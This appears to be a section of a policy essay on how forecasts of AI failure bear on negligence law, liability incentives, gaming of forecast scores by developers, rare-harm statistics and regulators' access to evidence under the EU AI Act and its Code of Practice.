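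The third step requires distinguishing kinds of harm from single cases. Every company that uses a chatbot can foresee that some answers will be wrong. A better predictor helps identify which ones, which can change what precautions are reasonable. For example, under a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a company is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

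Suppose a company's chatbot gives harmful advice on 100 of 100,000 requests, causing $2,000 of damage each time. A person can check an answer for $10 and would catch every error. The expected harm per request is $2, so the formula doesn't require checks. Now suppose a predictor that costs 2 cents per request flags 1,000 requests, including 50 of the harmful ones. The expected harm of a flagged request is $100, so the formula requires the company to check it. For the other 99% of requests, the expected harm falls to about $1, which strengthens the company's case for leaving them unchecked.

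The same reasoning may apply to regulation. Article 9 requires developers of high-risk systems to identify "reasonably foreseeable" risks. If that phrase covers any risk that a good current method would reveal, developers will have to identify more risks as predictors improve, even if the law doesn't change.

Better predictors could also help victims prove their case. Llorca and colleagues (2023), cited by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, warn that unpredictable AI could make it hard to prove what caused a harm. If a company's records show that it received a forecast of failure and went ahead anyway, a court can more easily conclude that a different decision would have prevented the harm.

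### Would liability discourage better predictors?

That same record gives companies a reason to avoid making forecasts. How strong the reason is depends on the second step of the argument. In the chatbot example, checking the flagged answers costs $10,000 and running the predictor costs $2,000. The company's total costs under three rules are:

| The company pays for | Without a predictor | With a predictor |
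|---|---|---|
| only harm that it had predicted itself | $0 | $12,000 |
| harm that an available predictor would have flagged | $100,000 | $12,000 |
| all harm | $200,000 | $112,000 |

The objection that liability discourages prediction applies mainly to rules like the first, which base liability on what a company actually knew and so reward it for staying ignorant. The other two rules give the company a good reason to use the predictor.

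A weaker version of the objection still applies under the second rule. Companies aren't liable for failing to use a predictor that nobody has built, so they might prefer that it never exists. The first company to publish one would raise the standard for everyone, including itself. Strict liability avoids this problem, but it also makes companies pay for harm that nobody could have prevented, which might keep some useful services off the market. Alternatively, governments could pay independent researchers to build the first predictors.

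Legislators could also establish that recording a forecast of failure is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the Code does for reporting a serious incident. The rule should not excuse a company for ignoring its forecast. Otherwise, a company could predict a serious harm, do nothing and use the record as a defence.

### When the forecast becomes a target

If approval depends on accurate forecasts, developers will try to improve their forecast scores, and some ways of doing so don't help users. A developer could seek approval only for the easiest requests, where success is certain. It could train its system against a known predictor, so that failures move to cases the predictor doesn't cover. Or it could define success loosely, for example by counting a complaint as resolved when the customer gives up.

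Regulators can make it harder for developers to cheat. They can publish the share of requests that fall within the approved conditions alongside the success rate there, so that a system approved for 10% of requests doesn't look better than one approved for 60%. They can also keep test questions secret and replace them regularly, and ask independent graders to contact a random sample of customers. These measures don't end cheating, and small developers may struggle to pay for the extra checks.

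Current targets are at least as easy to game as forecast scores. A developer that has to report only an average can raise it by choosing easier test cases, and nobody checks later whether the average held. Scoring forecasts against real outcomes at least requires a developer to correctly predict results outside its own tests.

### Rare and severe harms

Confirming a forecast that a harm will be very rare takes many cases. If a system handles n independent cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a harm occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 cases therefore takes about 300,000 cases in which it doesn't occur. At 1,000 requests a day, that would take about ten months, and the count may have to start again if the system is updated.

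Engineers often estimate the chance of a rare accident by breaking it into more common steps. Suppose an AI agent causes a permanent loss of data only if it opens the wrong database (1 in 200 tasks), then deletes something there (1 in 50 of those), and the backup also fails (1 in 100 of those). The chance of a loss is one in a million per task, and the company can check each figure separately. But errors in the figures multiply, so if all three are half what they should be, the true chance is eight in a million. The steps may also have a common cause. If the network fault that leads the agent to the wrong database also disables the backup half the time, the chance is one in 20,000.

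Near misses provide more data than accidents, and the Code lists them as a reason to reassess a developer's safety framework. According to the Code, the information needed to understand an incident often disappears before anyone knows it happened, so developers have to keep records from the start.

For the most severe harms, even this won't produce forecasts that regulators can verify in time. Under the Code, the precautionary principle applies where data are too poor for a full assessment, and developers should then take account of trends in research and adoption. An uncertain forecast can justify adding a safeguard, because an unnecessary safeguard does limited harm, but it can't justify removing one, because the error might not be discovered until a catastrophe happens.

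### Access to the evidence

Developers hold most of the records needed for an audit, and they can limit what others see, as Anthropic did with METR's published assessment. A regulator that sees only what a developer chooses to send can't tell whether a forecast is accurate or selective.

The current rules give European regulators some access. Signatories to the Code must give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They can confirm it as late as two weeks before a model's release, which may leave the office only about a week to read a new framework. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendment expanded the office's enforcement role. Appendix 3.5 of the Code also requires independent external evaluators, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose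 AI Code of Practice*. Article 55 extends the Act's confidentiality rules to trade secrets, so developers have less reason to refuse access on grounds of secrecy.

Records of real use are harder to get. Under Article 72, companies and public bodies using a high-risk system "may" provide performance data, and law-enforcement authorities' sensitive operational data is exempt. Outsiders may therefore be least able to check forecasts for police systems, whose mistakes can lead to wrongful detention.

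Regulators can check some of a developer's forecasts without special access, by buying an ordinary subscription to a released model and running their own questions. This doesn't work for unreleased models or for failures that occur only in a customer's software. For those, a developer could deposit its forecasts with the regulator before release and keep numbered logs of the cases that follow. The regulator would then pick log entries at random to inspect. It would see only a small part of the developer's data, but the developer couldn't rewrite its forecasts or choose which failures to show.
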